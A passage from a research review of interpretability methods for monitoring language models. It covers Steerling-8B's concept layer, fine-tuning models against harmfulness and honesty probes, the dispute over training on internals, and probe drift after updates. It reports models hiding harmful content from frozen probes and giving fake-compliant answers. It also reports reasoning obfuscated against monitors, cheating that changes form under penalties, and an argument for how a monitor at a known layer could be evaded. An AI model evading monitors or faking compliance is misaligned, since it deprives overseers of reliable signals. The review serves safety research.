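One remedy, which Koh and colleagues had already used, is to train the predictor on the true concept labels instead of the encoder's values. A label is 0 or 1, so the predictor never learns to use the difference between 0.90 and 0.95. But it also isn't trained on the encoder's mistakes, which will be in its input when the model is used. The side channel is also a partial remedy, because it can carry the extra information instead. To keep information about the named concepts out of the side channel, the language model CB-LLM adds adversarial training, in which a classifier learns to detect that information in the channel and the channel learns to remove it.

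### How Steerling splits a prediction

The largest test of the idea so far is Steerling-8B, from the start-up Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with 32 layers and about 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly from left to right. The concept layer is between the last transformer layer and the unembedding, and contains about 4% of the parameters.

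The layer splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = Σ kᵢ · Kᵢ, û = Σ uⱼ · Uⱼ

Each of the 33,732 named concepts has a value kᵢ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from h, and a learned vector Kᵢ. Another 101,196 concepts have values uⱼ and vectors Uⱼ but no names, and the model works out for itself what to use them for. The remainder ε is whatever the concepts leave over. The unembedding is linear, so the score of a token y with unembedding vector W_y also splits into three parts:

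score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

The table shows an example with two coordinates and one concept of each kind. The activation is (3, 2), and the vector for the word "court" is (1, 1).

| Part | Vector | Contribution to "court" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concept "law", 0.8 × (2, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.4 |
| Unnamed concept, 0.5 × (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1.0 |
| Remainder | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.6 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 5.0 |

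Setting "law" to zero and leaving the other parts alone lowers the score from 5.0 to 2.6.

The three parts always add up to h because the remainder is defined as whatever the other two leave out, so in normal use Steerling's output is the same as if the concept layer were absent. Researchers could split the final activation of any ordinary model the same way, using a probe's score and a direction of their choice. Whether Steerling relies on its concepts therefore depends on how training shapes the three parts.

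The training loss is

L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

L_LM is the language-modelling loss. L_concept compares the named values with labels. L_rec trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the correctly labelled named concepts leave over, which shrinks the remainder, and L_indep penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts. Training also applies dropout to the remainder, randomly setting some of it to zero, so that the model can't depend on it too heavily. To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues adapted Koh's remedy by replacing the predicted named part with one built from the true labels. They did this every time at the start of training, about half the time later, and never by the end.

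### Where the names come from

No existing list of concepts was large enough, so Guide Labs built one with language models. A Mistral model wrote about 14 million different short tags for 44 million passages. Software grouped these tags into 80,000 clusters, removed the incoherent ones, named the rest and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages with the resulting concepts.

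The labels apply to whole passages, so L_concept has to combine the values of a concept at the separate tokens:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

With values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three tokens, P is 0.93. One high value is enough to make P high, and the model determines which token has it. A monitor would therefore work better if it read whole passages rather than single tokens.

Nine annotators, shown only the words most associated with each of 100 concepts, judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for names that other annotators had written. The labelling of the training text was rougher. A language model rated the labels' relevance at an average of 2.9 out of 5 on held-out passages.

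Few of the concepts are directly useful for safety. About 33,600 describe subject matter, and 38% of all the concepts fall under science. Roughly 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and only 8 concern alignment. All the labels come from reading text, so they can't separate a lie from an honest mistake in the same words. Transcript labels for RECAP's heads have the same limitation.

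### How much passes through named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction the concepts account for with

concept contribution = (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

In the example, this is 3.4/5.0, or 68%. For Steerling it was 85% after pretraining, 88% after further training on better data, and 89% after instruction tuning. These figures include both named and unnamed concepts, and three quarters of Steerling's concepts are unnamed. In the example, the named concept alone accounts for only 48%.

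The only published figure for Steerling's named concepts alone seems to come from an engineer's test of the model. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige (2026) ran it on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language" and found that named concepts accounted for 7% to 18% of the prediction at each token, with unnamed concepts making up most of the rest. One sentence is very weak evidence, and Morishige barely describes the method. But if the figure is typical, most of each prediction passes through channels that a monitor can't identify by name. Guide Labs could easily settle the question by publishing the three terms separately.

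Unnamed concepts may still be meaningful, because researchers can look at the words each one promotes and name it afterwards, as in Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*. But there is reason to doubt that the 101,196 of them are all separate ideas, because Madsen and colleagues built all the unnamed vectors from the same 256 underlying directions to save memory. The unnamed part can therefore vary in only 256 dimensions out of 4,096, and may work more like a compact ordinary activation than a long list of concepts.

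The measure can also overstate the role of concepts when contributions cancel, because it ignores their signs. If the named part adds 10 to a score, the unnamed part subtracts 9 and the remainder adds 1, the concept contribution is 95%, even though the remainder supplied half of the final score of 2. Large opposing contributions do occur in trained transformers, as in Oskin's models under output pressure.

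The evidence on whether Steerling needs the remainder is mixed. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design without one. Madsen and colleagues later trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without the remainder. They kept it because the model without it predicted text clearly worse throughout training and scored about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. But *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026), the post announcing the model, reports that deleting the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results could be true if the remainder helps the model learn but matters less afterwards. As with LayerSkip, multiple-choice scores may also fail to show damage to written answers.

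### How far Steerling measures leakage

Madsen and colleagues discuss leakage but test for it only indirectly. Their independence loss, which is higher when the named and unnamed parts carry more overlapping information, fell from 1.9 to 1.5 in the second stage of training and then rose to 2.9 after instruction tuning. The loss also detects only linear overlap. For example, if a named value is −1, 0 or 1 equally often (after subtracting its average) and an unnamed value is its square, the correlation between them is zero, even though the first completely determines the second.

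More importantly, independence is the wrong test for the leak in the sports example, because the information about gender is inside a named value. Keeping that information out of the unnamed channels would improve the independence score but wouldn't remove the leak.

A more relevant measure uses a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the words that each named concept's vector promotes match the concept's name. Steerling scored 3.7 after pretraining and 3.8 after instruction tuning. This shows that most of the vectors push the output in roughly the direction their names suggest, but the measure doesn't test what else affects the value that multiplies the vector.

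A small experiment on how long to keep substituting the true labels gives the clearest evidence that names can drift. The match between names and words rose to about 3.7 when labels replaced the model's own values half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when the substitution faded to zero during pretraining. L_concept was active in both models, and they did equally well at predicting text and on benchmarks. The language-modelling loss evidently does not keep the names accurate, so a developer who watched only capability would not notice the difference. In Steerling itself, the substitution faded out only in the second stage and the match held, perhaps because the vectors had already settled.

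Ismail and colleagues also found that, at every model size, probes on the concept representation had a higher AUC than probes on what was left over. This suggests that information about the named concepts is mainly in the concept representation, but it doesn't show whether that representation also contains other information. Researchers could test this directly by rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. They could also take examples with the same concept labels and try to predict an unrelated property, such as an athlete's gender, from the exact concept values.

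### Capability compared with ordinary models

The table compares the base model with other developers' models of similar size, using the average score on seven benchmarks and the individual scores on two of them. The other models were released between 2023 and early 2025 and used 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

| Model | Average (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
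| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

After instruction tuning, the gap was wider. Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, against 55.4% for Llama 3 8B.

These comparisons are weak evidence of how much the concept layer hurts performance, because the models also differ in data, compute and design. Some of Steerling's weaknesses have other causes. Its pretraining data contained little mathematics and code, and Madsen and colleagues attribute a decline in its MMLU score to a schedule that hid too many tokens late in pretraining.

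Smaller models give a cleaner comparison. Ismail and colleagues trained ordinary and diffusion language models of three sizes with and without the concept layer, and their average benchmark scores were almost the same. Madsen and colleagues fitted scaling curves to a larger set of models and concluded that the layer worsens performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with model size. That is plausible, but the fits are loose. The concept layer holds up to 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which distorts the curves. The fitted curves also imply that models with a concept layer would eventually predict text better than models without one. The largest runs used about 1/250 of Steerling's compute, and there is no matching 8-billion-parameter model without the layer to compare Steerling with.

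### Steering and safety

If the output depends on a concept, changing the concept should change the output. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 random concepts by adding each concept's vector to the activations in the upper layers while the model wrote. A language model rated how strongly the concept appeared and how good the text was, each from 0 to 2. After pretraining, adding the vector scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while naming the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59.

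About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The network that detects a concept and the vector that represents it in the output are separate parameters, and nothing had trained the detector to respond to the vector. Madsen and colleagues added short training phases that rewarded this response, and steering then scored 1.25 and 1.06. Steering brought out concepts more strongly than prompting had, but the text was still worse.

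The main safety result comes from Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). Guide Labs gave the base model harmful prompts from the WildGuard dataset, suppressed the concepts active in harmful answers, and copied in the pattern of concept values from the sentence "I cannot help with that." The share of prompts that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%, which Guide Labs says was a better result than fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 examples.

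This shows that the concept values can control behaviour, but it is a weak test of a safety system. Copying the values of a refusal into any prompt will tend to produce a refusal, so the method still needs a way to decide which prompts are harmful. Guide Labs does not report how often harmless prompts were refused, how much each intervention contributed, or how well any concept detects harmful requests or deception. Its AUC of 0.962 for detecting named concepts is an average over a list of mostly ordinary subjects.

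### Compared with an ordinary probe

An ordinary probe can read content that the model stores but hardly uses, as with RECAP's heads. In Steerling, each named concept's value multiplies a vector that goes into the output, so the model uses the content as well as storing it. But part of the prediction passes through the remainder and the unnamed concepts instead, and the share that passes through the named concepts may be small.

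The concept layer is limited in what it can reveal because it comes after all 32 transformer layers. It constrains the last step, from the finished activation to the choice of token, but not how the earlier layers compute. It may also share the disadvantage that Jiao and colleagues found for harmfulness probes at the last layer.

Attention also reads only from the transformer layers below the concept layer, so a plan to mislead the user could pass from one token to the next without going through the concept layer. The concept layer would register only the plan's effect on each word, and the words might form an ordinary sentence about an everyday subject.

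A concept layer halfway up the network would constrain the computation more, because the upper layers would have to work from the concepts. It would have to omit the remainder or keep it very small, since otherwise the upper layers would receive the original activation unchanged. Removing the remainder made the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse even when only the unembedding depended on the concepts, and would probably do more harm if half the network did.

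## Fine-tuning a model against a probe at a chosen layer

RECAP's heads and Steerling's concept layer reward a model for representing content where a monitor can read it. A developer can also penalise content through probe-guided fine-tuning, in which a probe scores the model's activations for a property such as harmfulness and training changes the model to lower the score. Many safety researchers think this is a mistake, because the model could learn to hide the property from the probe while behaving as before. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by a team in Zurich and Tübingen, tests whether this happens. The result depended mainly on whether the team kept refitting the probe as the model changed.

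### How the penalty works

The experiments start from models that misbehave. The harmfulness experiments used a version of Mistral 7B whose developers had not trained it to refuse, and Llama 3 8B after abliteration, which removes the direction in a model's activations that produces refusals. The honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model that often contradicts its stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to.

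The first harmfulness probe is linear and gives each activation h a score z(h), where a positive score means harmful. It was trained on the model's activations for 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. Each token has the same label as the answer it belongs to.

Fine-tuning then holds the probe still and changes the model. At each step, the model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the loss is

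L = L_probe + β · L_KL

L_probe = average over answer tokens of max(0, 1 + z(h))

L_KL = average of D_KL(p_base ‖ p) over ordinary instructions

A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, a token on the boundary adds 1, and a token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. The penalty therefore pushes activations onto the harmless side of the boundary until their score reaches −1. L_KL, weighted by β = 4 or 16, limits drift from the original model's predictions, p_base.

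The team read harmfulness at layer 19 of 32. For honesty, they applied the penalty at layers 20 to 35 of 40 and combined the results. The loss has no term for what the model should write on a harmful prompt. The penalty changes the activations at the chosen layer, and the text changes only because later layers compute the next token from them.

They also tried a stricter detector, made of 16 probes on the same layer, which flags a token if any of them gives a positive score. L_probe then adds up the penalties from all 16. In the linear version, the probes read the activation directly. In the non-linear version, the activation first passes through a layer of simple units, so the decision boundary can be curved.

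### Hiding the content or dropping the behaviour

The same probe can supply opposite training signals. The table compares this penalty with a loss that, like RECAP's, rewards readability. Both use the same kind of formula so they can be compared. The readability loss is max(0, 1 − y · z), where y is 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one.

| The model's answer | Probe score | Loss that rewards readability | Loss that penalises the content |
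|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the probe can tell | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Harmful, but hidden from the probe | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A readability loss increases when the model hides harmful content from the probe. A penalty on the probe's score depends only on that score, so a hidden harmful answer does as well as a harmless one. Training will tend towards whichever is easier to reach, hiding harmful content or no longer producing it, and a developer who looks only at the loss can't tell which happened.

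### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

The team compared three ways of handling the probe during training. A frozen probe keeps its first weights throughout. A continuously updated probe trains further after every change to the model, starting from its current weights. A retrained probe starts from scratch each time. For both kinds of refitting, the team runs the original labelled answers through the current model to get new activations.

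A one-dimensional example shows why refitting matters. Suppose harmful answers have an activation of 2, harmless ones have −2, and the probe's score equals the activation. If the model subtracts 3 from every activation, harmful answers move to −1 and harmless ones to −5. The frozen probe's penalty is now zero, even though the model may write the same answers as before.

A refitted probe would put its boundary halfway between the two groups again, at −3. Harmful answers would score 2, as they did at the start, and the penalty would return. Shifting all the activations by the same amount therefore doesn't lower the loss once the probe is refitted. The model can still lower it by writing answers whose activations lie among the harmless ones, or by bringing the activations of harmful and harmless text closer together. The second option would damage monitoring, because no new probe could separate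 the two groups well.

With frozen probes, the models did roughly what the example describes. In the abliterated Llama, the activations of harmful and harmless answers moved across the probe's boundary together within a few steps, but the two groups stayed separate from each other. The probe loss went to zero, but harmfulness on 100 test prompts stayed above 0.40 in every frozen-probe run. StrongREJECT measures harmfulness by automatically grading, from 0 to 1, how much an answer would help someone do harm.

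A shift like this moves every score by the same amount, so the frozen probe's threshold fails, but the probe still ranks harmful answers above harmless ones and its AUC barely changes. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, suggest the same explanation for an earlier experiment. They trained the small model Gemma 3 1B on toxic comments, with a penalty from a frozen probe. Afterwards that probe had an AUC of 0.94, against 0.97 in a model trained without the penalty. A developer could easily catch this form of evasion by scoring some text already known to be harmful, because the scores for that text would have dropped too.

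The updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, but the angle between two probes is a poor measure of how much the model changed its representation of harm. In a space with so many dimensions, very different weights can read the same property. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to different samples of text from one model, and the probes' weights had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees.

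### Less harm, but many broken answers

The table shows StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests that the team did not use in training or to choose which version of each model to test. For comparison, it includes scores for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, abliterated |
|---|---|---|
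| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| One linear probe, retrained | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 non-linear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 16 non-linear probes, retrained | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| DPO with 750 pairs of answers | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The gap between frozen and refitted probes is large in both models. The smaller differences are less reliable. A second evaluation on the same 40 requests gave 0.35 instead of 0.22 for the Llama model trained against one updated probe. Updating does better in some rows of the table and retraining in others, so it is unclear which works better. On Mistral, DPO matched probe training once both had 5,000 pairs.

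Probe training also worked well when an attacker wrote the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scored 0.59 under this attack, and the model trained against 16 updated probes scored 0.07. The paper's other attack, which searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply, is less informative because it lowered the scores of the two untrained models, from 0.73 to 0.52 and from 0.76 to 0.34. It was evidently a poor way to get harmful answers from models that already comply.

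In the versions the team selected, at most 1% of answers to harmful prompts were explicit refusals, so the low scores do not mean that the models learned to refuse. Much of the rest was disrupted text, especially from Mistral, such as one repeated sentence or a numbered list with no content. Some answers interpreted the request as harmless. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" can be an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others only appeared to comply, for example with a cryptocurrency-mining script that could not have worked.

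All these answers satisfy the loss, which rules out one region of activations without specifying where they should go instead. The term that preserves ordinary behaviour covers only ordinary instructions, so nothing rewards coherent text on harmful prompts. Penalising one undesirable property can evidently encourage another, and fake compliance is particularly awkward because the model presents useless instructions as real ones.

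The models mostly kept their ordinary ability, partly because the team considered only versions that retained at least 95% of the original average on three benchmarks. Within that average, Llama's score for following precise instructions fell from 58% to 51% with both updated detectors, though with 100 questions the drop could be chance. The models rarely refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

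The improvement was also fragile. Abliteration barely affected the models trained against updated probes, as expected, since they had few refusals to remove. But 75 steps of fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of the Llama model trained against 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The team suggests, but did not test, that the fine-tuning overrode the small set of added weights that produced the improvement. As with RECAP's heads, a developer would probably have to keep applying the method during later training.

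### Honesty under pressure

The honesty experiment had a cleaner result. It used MASK, which measures how often a model's answers under pressure do not contradict the belief it states when asked plainly. Qwen3-14B scored 0.47 before training. Training against one updated linear probe at each layer raised the score to 0.63, 16 non-linear probes raised it to 0.70, and 16 linear probes to 0.75, with average benchmark performance close to the original.

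After training, the answers stayed coherent and on topic. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and suppressed records, while a trained model wrote that the fossil evidence was overwhelming. MASK measures only whether the model contradicts its belief about the main claim, so an answer can count as honest and still contain factual errors. The trained model's article, for example, falsely said that a museum had first mislabelled the dinosaur as *Diplodocus*.

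These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The team measured honesty on 100 prompts after each of up to 30 training steps, chose the best eligible step, and reported its score on those same prompts. A score near 0.5 on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.05, so the best of many scores will tend to be inflated by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 23 or 28 points, but it could explain much of the 16-point rise with one probe per layer.

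It is unclear why honesty training left the text intact when harmfulness training did not. Reading 16 layers may constrain the model better than reading one, but the two experiments also differ in the model, the property and the text used to limit drift, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of layers.

### Whether fresh probes still work

After training, the team fitted new linear probes to each selected model and tested them on 250 held-out examples per class. The table gives the AUC at whichever layer worked best.

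| Model tested | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against one updated probe per layer | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training against 16 updated non-linear probes per layer | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed how well a newly trained probe could read either property, so the method made the content neither harder nor easier for a new monitor to read.

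The AUC at the best layer could hide damage at other layers, which would matter to a developer who has already chosen which layer to read. The team also fitted a harmfulness probe at every layer after every step. AUC stayed high almost everywhere, but some later layers became harder to read when the team had retrained the probe from scratch each time. The best-layer AUC was still 0.84 to 0.90 in that case, so the change would not have been visible from it alone.

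The near-perfect figure for dishonesty comes from examples in which someone had instructed a model to lie. On MASK, where models lie under pressure, a fresh probe had an AUC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after it. Training did little harm there, but the probe was already weak. Fresh probes stayed at 0.99 or above on lies from a game in which the model tries to convince someone.

A larger gap is that the main test uses answers from existing datasets, not answers written by the trained models. It shows that the model still represents harm in text it processes. Monitoring is harder because it requires recognising the harmful or dishonest answers that the model itself still produces after training has removed the easily detected ones. The probe is most likely to have missed these remaining answers.

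In the paper's one example from a trained model's own output, a harmless dessert recipe, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The team takes this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but the probe could equally be reacting to alarming words, as Tsatsos's probes partly did.

Wehner and Fritz also tried a gentler way of training on a probe. They had Gemma write five answers to each prompt, used a probe to pick the most and least toxic, and trained the model with DPO to prefer the least toxic one. The probe only picked the answers, and no gradient passed through it into the model's activations. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, and a new probe trained afterwards had an AUC of 0.93. When a text classifier picked the answers instead, the share fell to 11%, but a new probe had an AUC of only 0.77.

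They suggest that sorting by probe encourages the model to keep toxicity readable. This is speculative, since in both cases the model sees only pairs of answers and never the probe's scores. The results come from a single run, and a less toxic model may also produce fewer toxic answers for fitting and testing a probe. Still, training on the text alone did not protect the monitor, which is relevant to the wider debate about what developers should train on.

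### The dispute over training on internals

In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training a model with interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes (2026) quotes the core of his argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Mowshowitz holds that developers should train only on a model's output, and not on what their tools show about how the model arrived at it. His reason is that developers use these tools to detect misbehaviour, and training on the results selects for misbehaviour that the tools miss, so they would fail when developers need them most.

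The best-known evidence for this is in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reports that penalising "bad thoughts" in a model's chain of thought did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent. Training against frozen probes had a very similar effect on activations, but the damage was easier to repair because a new probe could still find the harmful content.

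Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, fully agrees with Mowshowitz's argument for language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect any bad thought. He makes an exception for a design closer to the human brain, with beliefs and desires in separate parts. An interpretability tool would read the beliefs, and its output would be used to change only the desires, so training would not directly push the beliefs into a form that the tool can't read. Byrnes concedes that such a system could still happen upon a deceptive plan that the tool misses and then learn to repeat it. A commenter on the essay suggests using gradient routing to build this separation, but doubts whether a language model has distinct parameters for desires.

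In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for studying the technique before ruling it out. Nanda points out that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that whether internals are a worse proxy than outputs is an empirical question. Internals might capture things that outputs don't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that someone was watching. Nanda doesn't claim that frontier developers should adopt the technique, and expects the engineering burden to prevent this for now. A commenter disagrees about the burden, estimating that the changes would take a few days.

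The essay responds partly to criticism of Goodfire, a company that wants to use interpretability to see what a model would learn from each piece of data and then change what it learns. Critics want to keep interpretability out of training so that it can be used to test models. Nanda replies that it is not yet a reliable test, since no existing lie detector is good enough to trust, and that training against one tool would not necessarily ruin others. For example, non-linear probes may still work if training defeats linear ones.

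Training only on outputs can also affect tests that are kept out of training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model can learn to write safe-looking reasoning even when the monitor used in training sees only its final output. One reason is that a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise the habit to its reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay from April 2026 that reviews both sides, tentatively recommends using some measures of good behaviour in training and keeping others for evaluation. This seems sensible, provided the measures kept for evaluation differ enough from those used in training. The fresh probes in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments learned from the same labelled data as the probes that the models trained against, so they are a fairly weak example of a separate test.

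The experiments count against the categorical version of Mowshowitz's rule, because the models behaved better and new probes still worked. Nanda worried more about probes that developers regularly retrain than about frozen ones, because he expected repeated retraining to eventually produce models that nobody can probe. The experiments showed little of this damage, except in the later layers when the probes were retrained. Nanda also expected retraining to make the technique more effective, and the results clearly support that.

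But it is hard to test what happens "eventually" with such short runs. Harmfulness training lasted at most 50 steps of 16 answers each, or 800 answers in total. In the honesty experiment, the two models checked with fresh probes had trained for only 17 and 18 steps, on fewer than 300 answers each. Frontier developers apply far more optimization pressure in reinforcement learning, and the few layers that became harder to read may be an early sign of what longer training would do.

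The models also had little to gain by hiding. Nothing in the loss rewarded harmful or dishonest answers, so a model could stop giving them without being penalized. Nanda makes the related point that training finds the easiest solution, and will tend to break a safeguard if this is the only way to do well on the task. In experiments by Ward and colleagues, where cheating did earn reward, penalizing detected attempts only changed how the model cheated. The probe experiment would be a much harder test if lying helped the model complete a task.

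Finally, the team could tell hiding from real improvement because they had an independent measure of behaviour. A grader can recognise a harmful answer from its text, and MASK compares a model's answer under pressure with the answer it gave without pressure. A probe would be most valuable as a training signal for deception that leaves no trace in the text. But if the loss fell to zero there, a developer would have no such measure to show whether the model had stopped deceiving or had learned to hide the deception from the probe.

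## Whether a known read-out point is easier to evade

A method that makes content readable at a chosen layer also fixes where the monitor will look. The worry about this can be put as a short argument:

1. Steering gathers the content a monitor needs at one known layer, so an attacker, or later training that works against the monitor, has only one place to change.
2. The model may store the content there without using it, so changing it leaves the model's behaviour as it was.
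3. The probe can therefore go quiet while the misbehaviour continues, and this takes less effort than in a model whose content stayed where ordinary training put it.

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, suppose the layers above layer 20 use only the second coordinate. Moving harmful prompt A from (2, 1) to (−2, 1) then changes the probe's score from 2 to −2 without changing the model's answer.

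If the later layers do use the first coordinate, changing it also affects the model's behavior, but an attacker may want that effect. A model that refuses because it represents a request as harmful will probably comply once that representation is gone. The later layers' use of the coordinate protects a monitor only when the model needs the content to misbehave. A model probably needs to represent a plan to deceive someone in order to carry it out, but it does not need to represent a request as harmful in order to comply.

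The reply to the worry has two parts. One is that clearer content leaves a wider margin. For a linear probe s = w · x + b, the shortest change that brings a positive score down to zero has length

s / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. With w = (1, 0), prompt A is 2 away from the boundary, and training that placed it at (4, 1) would double the distance. The other part is that a loss like RECAP's, whose targets come from outside the model, rewards readable content and never rewards hiding it.

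Both points are true, but neither settles whether a known read-out point is easier to evade. If nothing downstream depends on the content, an attacker can move it a long way as easily as a short way. And the head loss encourages readability only while it is applied. How much the risk matters depends on who or what is moving the content.

### Outside attackers

Knowing which layer a probe reads probably helps an outsider little. Someone who can only send text to a model cannot set its activations, and usually cannot measure them either. An outsider with the weights can measure all the activations, and can find a good read-out point in an ordinary model by sweeping its layers with a few hundred labelled examples. Developers also don't keep such choices very secret, as Kramár and colleagues' published account of the Gemini probes shows.

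The margin has had a real test, in Dingeto's work on RECAP. An adversary falsified the verbalizer's English description of an activation, replacing a word that had occurred in the text with one that had not. The adversary picked whichever lie did best on the usual check, which rebuilds the activation from the description. The best lies avoided about 87% of the penalty that a random lie would have incurred, so that check had become nearly useless. A separate probe then compared each claim with the activation itself. It separated true claims from lies with an AUC of 0.95 on the RECAP model and 0.51, or guessing, on the control model. Against a harsher adversary that also knew the probe, the figures were 0.91 and 0.24. (Below 0.5, the lies score higher than the truths.)

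The control probe also read an activation that the adversary could not change, but it failed because its signal was weak. Its AUC was only 0.73 even against random lies, and an adversary with many words to choose from can find the ones that a weak probe gets wrong. The test therefore supports the claim about margin. With its threshold set on separate data, the RECAP probe still caught 88% of the lies chosen to suit the reconstruction check.

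The test does not bear on the claim about location, because the adversary edited only the description and left the activation unchanged. Dingeto excluded attacks on the activations themselves from the test's scope. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* acknowledges that attacks optimised against monitors that read activations can succeed, so such attacks are a real possibility. The protection also covered only the words that had heads.

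Some evidence supports the point about external targets. In Dingeto's experiments with template stories, the verbalizer and the model that rebuilt the activation trained together. With ordinary models, the pair developed private codes in all five runs, in which the verbalizer wrote false statements that the other model had learned to rely on. This happened in none of the five runs with RECAP models, apparently because the content was already easy to read and a code would have helped little.

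### Ordinary later training

Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can break a probe even when it isn't meant to evade monitoring. Dingeto fitted probes to models partway through training, froze the probes, and continued training the models. Within 1,500 steps, the probes performed close to chance for all three random seeds.

The information had survived, and Dingeto recovered it without labels. Dingeto ran the same text through the old and new versions of the model to get pairs of activations, then fitted a linear map (plus a shift) that takes each new activation back to its old counterpart. In the two-dimensional example, the 90-degree turn moved harmful prompt A from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). The map (x₁, x₂) → (x₂, −x₁) takes it back to (2, 1) and does the same for the other three prompts, so the old probe works again. Dingeto's maps, fitted on about 7,000 pairs, restored the probes in all nine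 cases, including six in which the two models had been trained from different seeds. Real drift is more complex than the example, though, and a pure rotation recovered only about half of what the probes had lost.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how often this happens with routine updates. The benchmark covers two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, with frozen probes for harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. The updates included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory; LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights; and QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

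| Update | Cases | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 54% | 14% |

The property being probed mattered about as much as the update to the model. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that detect requests a model should refuse. The choice of updates may explain part of the gap, since two of the seven fine-tuning runs trained the models to remove personal information from text.

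For harmful requests, AUC fell by a median of only 0.024 across all updates, but the share of harmful requests caught at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

Duan then tried to repair a subset of 216 cases. In 105, the probe still worked well enough, and in the other 111, a label-free map like Dingeto's was sufficient. The standard for a repair was lenient, since a probe needed only to regain half of its lost AUC or get back above 0.70. Still, the repaired probes for harmfulness and personal information were typically about as good as the originals.

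The repair requires a developer to keep the old model and run both versions on the same text. If that text contains few examples of what the monitor is meant to detect, the map could fit well on average but still be wrong for those examples.

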